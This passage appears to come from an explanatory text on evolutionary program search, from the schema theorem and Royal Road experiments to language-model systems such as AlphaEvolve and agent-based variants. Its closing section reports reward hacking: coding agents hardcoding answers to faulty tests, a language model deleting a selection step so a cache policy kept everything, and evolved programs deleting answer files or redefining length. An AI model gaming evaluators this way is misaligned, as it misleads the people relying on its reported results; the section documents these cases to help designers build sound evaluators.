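Here *m* is the number of strings that now match the schema, *f* is their average fitness, and *F* is the population's average fitness. The next factor covers damage from crossover, where *c* is the crossover rate, *L* is the string length, and *d* is the distance between the schema's first and last fixed bits. The share of possible cuts that fall between those two bits is *d*/(*L* − 1). The last factor covers mutation, where *u* is the chance that any one bit flips and *o* is the number of fixed bits in the schema.

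Suppose 50 strings in a population of 200 fit 11#########, and their average fitness is 20% above the population's. With a crossover rate of 0.7 and a mutation rate of 0.005, the schema theorem predicts an average of at least 50 × 1.2 × 0.93 × 0.99, or about 55, matching strings in the next generation. For 1#########1, with the same fitness and starting count, every crossover cut falls between the two fixed bits, so the crossover factor drops from 0.93 to 0.3 and the minimum falls to about 18.

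The theorem's figure of 18 copies for the second schema is a lower bound, not a prediction that the schema will decline. The theorem counts every cut between the fixed bits as a loss, but if both parents begin and end with 1, so will their children. Crossover can also create the schema from one parent that begins with 1 and another that ends with 1. *Schemata Evolution and Building Blocks* uses an exact equation that includes such gains.

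Short schemas with above-average fitness can multiply exponentially only for a while, a limit that common summaries of the theorem leave out. If the first schema kept growing by the same factor, it would have more than 360 copies after twenty generations, but the population is only 200. The population's average fitness rises as the schema spreads, so the schema's advantage shrinks. White lists this among the standard criticisms, along with the fact that the theorem covers only one generation, though later, more general versions address much of the criticism.

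### The building-block hypothesis

The building-block hypothesis, a restatement of Holland's argument about compact groups of bits, is that genetic algorithms succeed because crossover combines short, fit schemas into longer, fitter ones. This doesn't follow from the schema theorem, though people often treated it as a consequence. The theorem describes what happens to schemas that already exist, and in it crossover can only break them up.

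White distinguishes this hypothesis from a stronger version, in which the algorithm always settles on the pattern with the best average fitness over all possible strings. Experiments make the stronger version unlikely. White considers the ordinary version vague enough to be true under some interpretations, but such vagueness is a weakness in a scientific hypothesis. *The Fundamental Problem with the Building Block Hypothesis* (2008) objects that the hypothesis relies on unacceptably strong assumptions about how fitness is distributed over the possible strings. Belding (2001), in *Potholes on the Royal Road*, complained that people still used the hypothesis to justify claims about evolutionary algorithms although its validity was controversial.

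### The Royal Road experiments

In *The Royal Road for Genetic Algorithms*, Mitchell, Forrest and Holland (1992) tested the building-block hypothesis on problems that should have suited it. They divided a 64-bit string into eight blocks of eight bits. A block earned points only when all its bits were 1, and completing neighbouring pairs of blocks, each half of the string, and the whole string earned further bonuses. They expected crossover to assemble blocks into pairs, pairs into halves, and halves into the solution.

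The first results seemed to support the hypothesis. With a population of 128, the genetic algorithm needed an average of 590 generations with crossover and 1,022 without it. A hill climber, which improves a single string by small changes, never found the solution in 50 runs of 256,000 tests each. But when the experimenters removed the bonuses for pairs and halves, which they had expected to guide the search, the genetic algorithm needed only 427 generations.

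The proposed explanation is hitchhiking, the spread of bits that add nothing to fitness but share a string with bits that do. With the bonuses, a string with one complete pair of blocks scored 32, while a string with a single complete block scored 8. Descendants of the first string therefore took over the population within a few generations, carrying many 0s from its unfinished blocks. As those 0s spread, the population often lost blocks that other strings had already completed, and the search had to find them again.

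A later comparison, in *When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?*, was more damaging. Mitchell, Holland and Forrest tried three hill climbers on a version that gave eight points for each complete block and no bonuses.

| Method | Average tests to find the solution |
|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | 61,334 |
| Random-mutation hill climbing | 6,179 |
| Steepest-ascent hill climbing | not found in 256,000 |
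| Next-ascent hill climbing | not found in 256,000 |

Random-mutation hill climbing flips one random bit and keeps the new string unless the score goes down. The two methods that failed accept a change only if the score goes up, and Mitchell and Forrest, in *Fitness Landscapes*, attribute the large difference in performance to this rule. A block with seven 1s scores no higher than a block with none, so from most strings no single flip raises the score. Random-mutation hill climbing can move between strings with equal scores until it completes a block by chance. It then rejects any flip that would break that block.

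Its speed is also easy to predict. If every flip fell in the same block of eight bits, completing that block would take about 301 tests on average. When only one of the eight blocks is still unfinished, seven flips in eight fall in finished blocks and are wasted, so the last block takes about eight times as long. Adding up the stages gives

301.2 × 8 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/8) ≈ 6,549 tests,

which is close to the 6,179 that the experiment found.

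Mitchell and colleagues calculated how fast an ideal genetic algorithm could be. This algorithm draws a new random string for each test, detects any complete block, and immediately adds it to a saved string. Its expected time is about 256 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/8), or roughly 700 tests. No real algorithm could work this way, since the blocks would have to be specified in advance. But the calculation shows that combining blocks can, in principle, solve this problem in about one-ninth as many tests as changing one bit at a time. The real genetic algorithm needed almost ninety times as many tests as the ideal one, at least partly because hitchhiking kept it from sampling the blocks independently.

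### When crossover helps

To come closer to the ideal, a genetic algorithm needs a large population and selection slow enough that no position has the same bit in nearly every string. Selection must also be strong enough to preserve the blocks the algorithm has found, and crossover frequent enough to combine them quickly. These requirements conflict. For example, a high mutation rate restores variety but also breaks up blocks the algorithm has already found.

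Mitchell and colleagues sought a better balance on a string of 128 bits, with 500 candidates and much smaller differences in fitness between levels. The genetic algorithm and the hill climber took about as long to complete a first block. The genetic algorithm was then much faster at completing a pair of blocks and a group of four, and reached the group of four about twice as often. Neither method completed a group of eight within a million tests. Mitchell and colleagues called these results preliminary, and had designed this problem with the genetic algorithm's earlier difficulties in mind.

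Researchers now widely accept that crossover speeds up the search on some problems and slows it down on others. It is most likely to help when a problem has parts that the search can solve separately, the representation keeps each part together, and different members of the population have solved different parts. Mitchell and Forrest concluded that the building-block hypothesis alone isn't enough to identify such problems.

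Crossover faces a further difficulty with programs, because the usefulness of a branch often depends on the code around it. The branch *x* + 1 solved the worked example when crossover multiplied it by *x*, but in most other places it would not have helped. Langdon and colleagues cite work in which genetic programming sometimes did as well with mutation alone as with crossover.

"Headless chicken" crossover tests whether crossover is contributing to a search by replacing the second parent with a newly generated random program. If the search does just as well, the second parent's evolved code was not helping, and crossover was acting only as a large mutation.

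## Using language models to write the variants

Random mutation and crossover change code without using any information about what it does. A language model can replace them. The search algorithm gives the model an existing program and a prompt to improve it, and the evaluator scores the result. The rest of the evolutionary loop can stay the same.

Online bin packing, a common test for these systems, shows the difference. Items arrive one at a time, and a program must put each one into a bin immediately, using as few bins as possible. Suppose bins hold 150 units and items measure 20 to 100. The usual rule, Best Fit, uses the bin with the least room that can still take the item. If an item of 60 arrives and two open bins have 65 and 90 units left, Best Fit puts it in the first and leaves a gap of 5, which is too small for any item. Putting it in the second would have left a usable gap of 30.

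A better rule would avoid leaving gaps of 1 to 19. Random mutation can find this rule only if a comparison, the constant 20 and a suitable penalty all appear in the right places, and any one of them alone would probably not improve the score. A language model can write the whole change in one step, because the prompt gives the item sizes and the model has learned from human code how to handle such cases.

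Most of the offspring also run, because the model usually gets the syntax, variable names and types right. The designer therefore doesn't need a closed primitive set and can evolve ordinary source files. The model can also use information that a score leaves out, such as an error message or a relevant research paper.

Crossover takes almost no time or money, but a call to a language model takes seconds or minutes and costs money, so a search can produce far fewer offspring. The model's training also determines which edits are likely, and without intervention a model tends to generate the same ones repeatedly.

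### From walking robots to AlphaEvolve

In *Evolution through Large Models* (2022), Joel Lehman and colleagues used a model trained on code changes as the mutation operator. Together with MAP-Elites, this model produced hundreds of thousands of working Python programs that each built a walking robot in a simulation. The original model's training data did not include such robots.

Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) applied the idea to open problems in mathematics. It evolved a single short function inside a fixed program and kept the candidates on islands. It found a new bin-packing rule and new constructions for the cap set problem, which is to find the largest set of points in a grid with three positions in each dimension such that no three lie on a line. FunSearch needed many samples. *The Little Scientist* (Smith, 2026) cites two million programs and $800 to $1,400 of computing for one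 instance of a mathematical problem.

AlphaEvolve followed in May 2025. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, compare it with FunSearch:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What evolves | One function, up to 10–20 lines | A whole file, up to hundreds of lines |
| Language | Python | Any |
| Time to test a program | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many machines |
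| Samples from the model | Millions | Thousands |
| Benefit from a stronger model | None | Better results |
| Scores to improve | One | One or several |

Google has not released AlphaEvolve's code, so outside researchers mostly use open systems with the same basic design. OpenEvolve is a reimplementation with an archive and islands. ShinkaEvolve, from Sakana AI, is designed to use fewer samples. It chooses parents more carefully, rejects programs that are too similar to earlier ones, and adjusts how often it calls each of several language models. TurboEvolve, which Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) built on OpenEvolve, requests several different programs in one call and increases the number when an island stops improving.

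### One iteration of AlphaEvolve

A person supplies a complete starting program, which can be very crude, marks the parts that may change, and writes the evaluator. Novikov and colleagues illustrate the loop with a program that trains an image classifier.

1. **Sampling.** The system draws a parent from its database, along with a few other programs to serve as "inspirations". The database borrows from both MAP-Elites and island models, so the inspirations can be good in different ways.
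2. **Building the prompt.** The prompt contains the parent, the inspirations, their scores and instructions for proposing a change. The user can add equations, advice or whole papers. Some of the wording can vary at random, and a language model can write and evolve further instructions.
3. **Proposing a change.** The model replies with passages of the parent's code and a replacement for each. In the illustration, the parent classifies 86.2% of images correctly, and the model doubles the network from three blocks of layers to six and switches to a different training method. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast model, supplied many of the proposals in the 2025 experiments, and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro supplied occasional better ones.
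4. **Staged evaluation.** The system applies the change and runs the child on small or easy tests. Only a child that does well enough goes on to harder ones. This saves a lot of computing, since a full evaluation can take around 100 machine-hours. A language model can also grade qualities that are hard to measure, such as simplicity.
5. **Storage.** The child goes into the database with its scores and output, and can later become a parent or an inspiration.

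Many iterations run at the same time, so no part of the system waits for a whole generation to finish.

The inspirations replace crossover. *CODEEVOLVE* (Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025), which describes another open system, argues that splicing two long programs together is too error-prone. A model can instead read several programs and use an idea from one in another.

For mathematical problems, the evolved program is often itself a search method. Each program receives the best construction found so far, has a fixed time to improve it, such as 1,000 seconds, and is scored on the best construction it reaches. One slow call to a language model can therefore lead to millions of fast trials. Early programs tend to be good at making large improvements from a poor start and later ones at making fine adjustments, so a record may come from several programs run in succession.

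### What AlphaEvolve found

The best-known result concerns matrix multiplication. Multiplying two 4×4 matrices in the usual way takes 64 multiplications of single numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and using it twice handles the 4×4 case with 49. AlphaEvolve evolved a search program that found a method with 48 for matrices of complex numbers. The saving grows with matrix size, because a large matrix can be split repeatedly into 4×4 grids of blocks, with the method applied at each level. A matrix with 1,024 rows has five such levels, so the new method needs about 10% fewer multiplications than Strassen's, since (48/49)⁵ is about 0.90.

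Before this record, a method with 47 multiplications existed for arithmetic in which the only numbers are 0 and 1. Other methods also used fewer than 49, but Novikov and colleagues point out that they don't work on blocks and so don't extend to larger matrices. Multiplying two complex numbers takes at least three real multiplications, so the new method was at first no practical help with real numbers. In June 2025, Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic published a 48-multiplication method that needs no complex numbers.

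AlphaEvolve improved the best known method for 14 matrix sizes in all. On more than 50 other mathematical problems, it matched the best known construction about 75% of the time and beat it about 20% of the time. Some improvements were substantial, such as reducing the side of the smallest known hexagon that holds twelve hexagons of side 1 from 4 to 3.942. Others were tiny, such as a change from 0.380926 to 0.380924 in a problem set by Paul Erdős.

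Rival systems soon beat some of these records. One problem is to pack 26 circles into a unit square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. AlphaEvolve reached 2.63586, and Assumpção and colleagues reached 2.63598 with CodeEvolve. CodeEvolve passed AlphaEvolve's figure after about 900 calls to a small open model, at a cost of roughly $6.

Google also used AlphaEvolve on its own computers. By the company's figures, an evolved rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers an average of 0.7% of its worldwide computing resources, and faster code for one operation cut Gemini's training time by 1%. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) listed many more uses, again by the company's own account:

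- 30% fewer errors in detecting genetic variants, after changes to a model that corrects DNA sequencing data
- a rise from 14% to over 88% in how often a neural network finds workable solutions to a power-grid problem
- 20% less surplus writing to storage in Spanner, a Google database
- a 10.4% improvement in delivery routes for the company FM Logistic.

The list is a selection of successes, and Google doesn't report failures, costs or comparisons with simpler searches. The list is good evidence that the method has a wide range of uses, but not of how often it works.

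### Sixty-seven problems in mathematics

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) gives a more balanced picture, because it reports AlphaEvolve's failures as well as its successes on 67 problems. The researchers included the mathematician Terence Tao and one of AlphaEvolve's developers. AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several. Setting up a problem usually took no more than a few hours. AlphaEvolve was best at finding constructions that somebody could have found by combining existing ideas, given enough time. Georgiev and colleagues think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight.

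Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve always did much better when an expert on the problem used it, and that good advice in the prompt nearly always improved the result. In one experiment, the task was to find small sets of points with a certain property (Nikodym sets) in a finite plane of *q*² points. Without hints, AlphaEvolve could leave out only about *q* log *q* points. The researchers then told it that a set leaving out about *q*^1.5 points was possible, without suggesting a method. AlphaEvolve immediately found sets that left out a fixed fraction of that number, and eventually it matched the known result.

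A stronger language model helped less consistently. On a fairly easy problem, a cheaper model needed only about twice as many calls as the stronger one, and it cost about one-fifteenth as much per unit of input and one-thirtieth as much per unit of output. It could beat the published record for a few dollars, but it failed to find the most elaborate Nikodym sets. Runs that used only expensive models sometimes did worse than runs that mixed in cheap ones, perhaps because the cheap models' suggestions, though generally weaker, added variety.

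Georgiev and colleagues also asked for programs that solve a problem at every size, and scored each program on many sizes. Showing AlphaEvolve solutions only for small sizes made it more likely to find a general rule. In three dimensions, it found a slightly smaller Kakeya set, another kind of point set. A second Google system, Deep Think, then derived a proof, and a third, AlphaProof, turned it into a form a computer could check. For Nikodym sets in three dimensions, AlphaEvolve's construction was too complicated for Deep Think to analyse easily. The mathematicians simplified it by hand and got a better result than AlphaEvolve's.

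### Agents that test before they submit

In AlphaEvolve, the model writes each change in a single reply and cannot run it. If the change contains a small mistake, the candidate fails, and the mistake can only be corrected in a later iteration. In 2026 several groups instead used a coding agent, a language model that can edit files, run programs and read the output before it submits a change.

Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *AVO*, describe a system of this kind from the chip maker NVIDIA. They write the older approach as

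Vary(*P*) = Generate(Sample(*P*)),

where *P* is the collection of past programs with their scores. A fixed procedure does the sampling, and the language model only generates. AVO replaces both steps with

Vary(*P*) = Agent(*P*, *K*, *f*),

where *K* is a library of reference material and *f* is the evaluator. The agent chooses which old programs to read, what to try and when to run a test. If progress stalls, a supervising process reviews the run and suggests new directions.

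They applied AVO to the code that computes attention, a central operation in language models, on NVIDIA's B200 chip. Engineers had already spent months optimising this code by hand. The agent, which used Claude Opus 4.6, worked for seven days without help, tried more than 500 approaches and kept 40 versions. For the kind of attention in which each word can draw only on earlier words, its code ran 0.4% to 3.5% faster than NVIDIA's cuDNN library and 5.0% to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4, a leading open alternative. Without that restriction, its code was 1.8% to 2.4% faster than cuDNN on long inputs and not measurably faster on short ones.

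One of the agent's changes shows why testing was useful, because someone who only read the code could easily have expected the change to slow it down. The original code checked at every step whether it needed to rescale its running total, and skipped the rescaling if not. The check was slow because parallel threads had to wait for one another. The agent removed it, so the code always rescales but multiplies by 1 when no change is necessary. The new version does more arithmetic but runs 8.1% faster on unrestricted attention.

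These are NVIDIA's own measurements, from one run, on the same settings that guided the search. But the agent also adapted the code to a related form of attention in about 30 minutes, and that version beat cuDNN by up to 7.0%. The agent was improving on expert work, since its reference material included the source code of FlashAttention-4.

AVO kept only one line of descent in this experiment, so there was very little resembling a population or competition between candidates. It saved a new version if the version was correct and scored at least as well as the best so far. Random-mutation hill climbing followed the same rule in the Royal Road experiments.

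*AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) keeps more of the evolutionary structure. It puts one agent in charge of each of three islands, with a MAP-Elites archive and regular migration. Before each submission, an agent can write and run up to ten experiments. To measure what the experiments add, Peng and colleagues also ran the system without them. One task was bin packing with the sizes given earlier, using test sequences hidden from the agents. The table gives the percentage of bins used beyond a theoretical minimum, averaged over five runs.

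| Language model | AgenticEvolve | Without experiments | OpenEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3.42% | 5.54% | 5.74% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 4.46% | 6.30% | 5.54% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 3.70% | 5.98% | 6.13% |

All the runs started from Best Fit, which has an excess of about 6.55%. In one run, the agent generated 400 sequences of its own and measured where Best Fit wasted space. Bins with fewer than 20 units left accounted for 58% of the waste. The agent then estimated how much space a bin with a given amount of room would eventually waste, and wrote a rule that puts each item in the bin where it most reduces that estimate. Its first submission reduced the excess to 5.39%.

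The improvement carried over to a public set of test problems, where AgenticEvolve's programs averaged 2.9% to 4.1%, depending on the model, compared with 5.3% for FunSearch's rule and 5.8% for Best Fit. Results were similar on a second task, scheduling jobs in a workshop.

But experiments raised the cost of a bin-packing run from $0.34–$0.56 to $1.08–$4.48. For the same money, AgenticEvolve did about as well as OpenEvolve with GLM and better with the other two models.

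Peng and colleagues also tested whether the systems could recover twelve equations from data. AgenticEvolve recovered eleven, exactly or with negligible extra terms. The version without experiments recovered six, and PySR, a conventional genetic programming system, recovered one. This is a rare direct comparison between old and new variation operators, but each method had only one attempt at each equation.

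### How much the evolution contributes

A language model can often write a good program on its first attempt, and sometimes a very good one if asked a thousand times. Parents, archives and islands might therefore contribute little to the record results from AlphaEvolve or ShinkaEvolve. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) tested this in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* by comparing ShinkaEvolve with two much simpler methods.

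The first method, plain sampling, gives the model the same prompt many times and keeps the best program. The second, sequential sampling, generates a batch of programs, puts a random selection of those that ran into the next prompt, and repeats this for a few rounds. It uses scores only to pick the best program at the end. Each method had a budget of $20 for each of nine problems from the AlphaEvolve paper.

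Plain sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on two of the nine problems, tied on two and lost on five, while sequential sampling won four, tied two and lost three. Both were also faster, taking one to three hours per problem against about ten for ShinkaEvolve. Sequential sampling also matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on four problems. Two of the three researchers had worked at Sakana AI, which developed ShinkaEvolve, so they had no obvious reason to make it look bad.

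The comparison has limits. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem because of the cost, so some of the results may be due to luck. Nobody outside Google knows AlphaEvolve's budget, which was probably much larger, and its prompts contained more expert knowledge. On one problem, fitting as many equal spheres as possible against a central one in eleven dimensions, AlphaEvolve reached 593, while both sampling methods reached 438 and ShinkaEvolve reached 402. A $20 budget may be too small for the evolutionary methods to show their benefit. Sequential sampling also builds new programs from old ones, so its success is evidence against elaborate selection more than against evolution itself.

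Assumpção and colleagues found a larger benefit. They compared the full version of CodeEvolve with a basic evolutionary loop and with repeated prompting that used only the starting program. The full version had the best average on every problem. Only the full version beat AlphaEvolve at packing 32 circles into a square. With 26 circles, the basic loop needed more than twice as many evaluations to catch up. These averages come from three runs of the group's own system with a fairly small model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, whereas Gideoni and colleagues sampled from Gemini 2.5 Pro. A weaker model is less likely to write an excellent program in one attempt, so it may gain more from building on earlier ones.

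The choice of model affects these rankings. On the 26-circle problem, ShinkaEvolve reached 2.63598 with Gemini models in the test by Gideoni and colleagues. With Qwen, its best result in three runs by Assumpção and colleagues was 2.61551. This gap is far larger than the differences between rival systems that papers often report as progress.

Smith's experiment raises similar doubts about agents. He built an agent that followed the steps of the scientific method to design an algorithm for finding patterns in DNA, and the algorithm beat a standard tool. He then compared ten variants of the agent, each with parts of the procedure removed, with repeated independent samples from the same model. Seven of the ten did no better than the samples, and the complete procedure did worse while processing seven to eight times as much text. Smith concludes that most of the benefit comes from drawing many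 samples and selecting the best, which he sees as support for evolutionary systems with populations. This is one researcher's study of one problem, and his agents developed a single program at a time.

Peng and colleagues traced AgenticEvolve's gains specifically to its agents' ability to run experiments, so the gains conflict less with Smith's result than they seem to. With experiments switched off, the agents still had a long memory of the search, an archive and programs that had migrated from other islands, but their results were not statistically significantly better than OpenEvolve's. Peng and colleagues did not test the islands separately. In 169 of the 215 cases where an agent read a program from another island before submitting, the submission improved its own island's best score, but they had no runs without migration for comparison.

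Prompts can also distort such comparisons, because a system with better hints can appear to have a better search method. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for the circle problem contains expert advice, such as putting larger circles near the centre. ShinkaEvolve found its best known packing in all three runs with that prompt, but in only one of three with a minimal prompt.

The largest improvement that Gideoni and colleagues report came from reformulating a problem. One of the nine problems is to find the lowest possible bound on a quantity from Fourier analysis. AlphaEvolve had lowered the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and ShinkaEvolve and both kinds of sampling matched that. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that the search covered a wider class of functions and was easier to optimise. With the same $20 budget, all three methods reached 0.3482, an improvement nearly twenty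 times as large as AlphaEvolve's. None of the systems could have made this change themselves, because it was to the evaluator, which people write before the search begins.

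## Writing the fitness test and catching programs that cheat it

Holland's test for a sorting program checks that each number in the output is larger than the one before. It would make a poor fitness function. It rejects the correct answer 2, 5, 5, 9, because the second 5 is no larger than the first. It also accepts a program that always returns an empty list, because an empty list has no numbers out of order.

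Evolution has found this second loophole at least once. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune, Misevic and colleagues, 2020), a collection of anecdotes from researchers, describes a bug-repair system that "fixed" a faulty sorting program by making it always return an empty list. The program then got full marks on the test.

### From a wish to an evaluator

A better test for sorting checks that the output contains the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times, and that no number is smaller than the one before it. The designer then needs fitness cases that wrong programs fail. These should include lists with repeated numbers, lists with negative numbers, lists in reverse order and lists of many lengths.

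Tests that reject correct answers also encourage cheating, because a legitimate solution can't pass them. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) gave coding agents 154 hard programming problems, along with test files the agents could read and edit. Nine problems had faulty tests, most of which accepted only one of several valid answers. On these, the three commercial agents hardcoded answers to the tests in 22% to 44% of cases, compared with 0% to 2% on the other 145. The difference is large, though nine problems is a small sample.

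Although partial credit can reward the wrong thing, it lets selection favor better programs before any fully succeeds, as in Cramer's multiplication experiment. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) studied 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. One wanted to slice every edge of a shape with as few hyperplanes (planes in higher dimensions) as possible. AlphaEvolve soon reached the easy answer and then stalled, because the score did not show whether a failed attempt with fewer planes was close to succeeding.

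The mathematician suggested fractional scores, but warned that slicing 99% of the edges is a very different problem from slicing all of them. A member of the AlphaEvolve team recommended a high penalty for missed edges. For example, suppose the score is the number of planes plus 10 times the share of edges missed, and lower is better. Five planes that miss 1% of the edges score 5.1, which beats a complete solution with six planes, which scores 6. If the multiplier is 200 instead, the incomplete solution scores 7, so the complete one ranks higher.

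Many goals have more than one part. In *Harmony Harness*, Yu, Miculicich and colleagues (2026) evolved harnesses for agents that write software. A harness is the prompts, tools and control code around a language model. They wanted the software both to work and to resist attack. When they selected only for security, the share of tasks with secure code rose from 56.7% to 66.7%, but the share with code that was both secure and working stayed at 46.7%.

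Adding the two scores together can hide a weakness. A harness with 90% for function and 50% for security has the same average as one with 70% for each. Yu and colleagues instead scored each harness by its largest weighted shortfall from the best values found so far. If both best values are 95% and the weights are equal, the first harness's largest shortfall is 45 points and the second's is 25, so the second wins. They also used several weightings at once to keep harnesses with different strengths. In otherwise matched systems, this rule produced working and secure code on 76.7% of 30 tasks, compared with 70% for a weighted sum, a difference of two tasks.

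Limits meant to stop programs from running forever can have loopholes. One project in the Lehman collection limited the processor time each program could use. Evolution produced programs that slept forever, which uses no processor time. A limit on elapsed time would have stopped them.

Finally, the designer should keep some test cases out of the search to check whether the winning program works on inputs that played no part in selecting it. A designer who uses these held-out cases to choose between finalists needs another set for the final performance estimate, because that choice is also a form of selection.

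### Why selection finds the gaps

Suppose a program gives the wrong answer on 1% of inputs. Its chance of passing 300 randomly chosen cases is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the cases would probably expose the fault in a single program submitted by a programmer. But if a search generates 1,000 programs with this error rate, about 49 of them should pass all 300 cases.

More generally, a candidate's score is *f* = *w* + *e*, where *w* is how well it does what the designer wanted and *e* is the evaluator's error. Selection acts only on the total. Early in a run, *w* is often easy to improve, so the top candidates tend to be better programs. Once real improvements become rare, a candidate with a large positive *e* is more likely to come first, and its offspring inherit the code that exploits the error. That code may also be much simpler than a real solution, such as a single instruction that returns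 an empty list.

Reward hacking means scoring well on the evaluator without doing what the evaluator's author wanted. Random mutation can produce it, so it doesn't require any intention to deceive.

### Loopholes in older systems

The cases in the Lehman collection predate the use of language models as variation operators. In one experiment, the evaluator compared each program's output with correct answers stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores, although they were plainly still broken. One program had deleted the answer files when it ran, and with the files missing, the evaluator gave full marks to that program and the others.

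In another experiment, simulated creatures evolved to swim. The simulator used Euler's method, which moves each object in small time steps and assumes its speed stays constant during each step. The resulting errors are tiny for slow movements but build up for fast ones. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts quickly, which gave them free energy from these errors and let them swim at impossible speeds.

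A frictionless spring shows how large the effect can be. Its energy should stay constant, but Euler's method multiplies it by 1 + *ω*²*h*² at every step, where *ω* is the spring's angular frequency and *h* is the step length in seconds. With 100 steps per second, a spring with *ω* = 1 gains about 1% more energy in a second. A spring with *ω* = 30, which oscillates almost five times a second, gains 9% per step, so its energy grows more than 5,000-fold in a second.

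Fixing one loophole can expose another. Peter Krčah wanted simulated creatures that could jump, so he scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Some creatures evolved into tall towers that never moved. He then scored each creature by how far the block that started lowest rose above the ground. Evolution produced a creature with a heavy head on a long pole, which fell over and swung its foot into the air.

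A program can also win by crashing its opponent. In a student project where programs played five-in-a-row on an unlimited board, one evolved to place its mark extremely far away. Its opponents ran out of memory trying to store a board large enough to include the move and crashed, which counted as a loss.

Researchers submitted these stories because they were entertaining, so the collection can't be used to estimate how often programs exploit loopholes. It does show that a loophole can be in the scoring rule, the stored answers, the simulator or another program.

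### GenProg and the patches that deleted code

Automated bug repair provides better evidence of how often programs cheat, because another group rechecked a whole set of published results. Weimer, Nguyen, Le Goues and Forrest introduced GenProg in 2009 in *Automatically Finding Patches Using Genetic Programming*. The user supplies a faulty program, at least one test that fails because of the bug, and other tests that pass. GenProg then works as follows.

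1. It records which statements each test executes. Statements that only the failing test executes are the most likely to be changed.
2. Mutation deletes a statement, or inserts or substitutes a copy of a statement from elsewhere in the program. GenProg writes no new statements, on the assumption that the program probably already does the right thing somewhere else.
3. Crossover combines the edits of two candidates.
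4. The fitness function counts the tests that a candidate passes and gives extra weight to those that originally failed.
5. When a candidate passes every test, GenProg removes any edits that turn out to be unnecessary. The rest is the patch.

The 2009 paper reported repairing ten C programs, totalling 63,000 lines, in under 200 seconds on average. In 2012, Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt, Forrest and Weimer tried GenProg on 105 bugs from eight large open-source programs. Their paper's title includes the result, "Fixing 55 out of 105 Bugs for $8 Each". McDermott and O'Reilly's favourable account of GenProg is also from 2012.

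In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015), Qi, Long, Achour and Rinard reran the tests on patches from GenProg and two related systems, and read the code. The related systems were RSRepair, which makes edits similar to GenProg's but by random search, and AE, which tries single edits systematically.

| System | Bugs with a reported patch | Bugs with a patch that really passes the tests | Bugs with a correct patch |
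|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 3 |

Two faults explain the fall from 55 to 2. The first was in the evaluator, where some of the scripts that ran the tests checked only whether the program exited with a success code and ignored its output. A patch could therefore pass by making the program stop early without an error. Correcting this fault eliminated 37 of GenProg's 55 repairs.

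The second problem was that the tests covered too little. GenProg had often produced several patches for the same bug, and 110 of its patches did pass all the tests. Of those, 104 were equivalent to deleting a piece of functionality. If a program crashes while reading one kind of image, for instance, deleting the code that reads such images prevents the crash, and the patch passes as long as no test checks that the program can still read them. Some of the patches that Qi and colleagues examined introduced security holes.

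They also built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality. It found patches that passed the tests for 27 bugs and correct patches for three, at least as many as any of the other systems. On these bugs, GenProg's copying and crossover had no visible benefit over deletion alone. The weak tests would have misled any search method, but the results are strong evidence against counting a patch as a successful repair just because it passes the tests.

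### A cache policy that discarded nothing

Language models can write more elaborate exploits than random mutation can. A mathematician using AlphaEvolve told Bäuerle and colleagues that the system had defined its own type of list and changed the meaning of "length". In Python, getting an object's length runs the object's own method, so an evaluator that counts points this way may get whatever number the evolved program returns.

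Other exploits are very simple. When a language model processes a long prompt, it stores intermediate results for each word or part of a word in a cache, which can take up more memory than the model itself. An eviction policy chooses which cache entries to discard. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) used OpenEvolve to evolve such policies and scored them by how well the model then answered questions about long texts.

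Suppose the cache has 1,000 entries and the policy must discard 88% of them. The starting program rated every entry, reordered the 1,000 positions so that the 120 highest-rated came last, and selected those 120 with a final expression, `[-k:]`. In two of four runs, the language model dropped these five characters, so the program returned all 1,000 positions. The surrounding code kept every entry whose position was returned, without checking how many there were. The model answered well because the policy had discarded nothing.

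| Policy, at 88% compression | Reported score | Score after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved policy, first run | 95.6 | 68.2 |
| Evolved policy, second run | 95.6 | 27.0 |
| No compression | 95.7 | |
| Best existing policy tested | 70.6 | |
| Best policy from the group's other runs | 84.6 | |

Poudel and colleagues became suspicious because 95.6 was so close to the score without compression. They restored the missing expression and made the evaluator check that a policy returned exactly the permitted number of positions, with none repeated or out of range. Neither repaired policy beat the best existing one.

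The same exploit appeared in a longer run. This time, comments in the program marked the selection code as off-limits, but OpenEvolve still accepted changes to it, and its standard prompt did not mention the markers. At iteration 1,073, the best program did not use the exploit and scored 90.7 while discarding 83% of the cache. By iteration 1,264, a program that kept the entire cache and scored 95.6 had replaced it.

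### Checking outputs and locking the evaluator

The first defence is an output contract, a set of conditions that every output must meet before it is scored. One example is Poudel and colleagues' check on the number of positions. They classify any policy that breaks the contract as invalid instead of giving it a low score, so it cannot become a parent. To guard against the redefined list, the evaluator could copy the points into an ordinary list before counting them.

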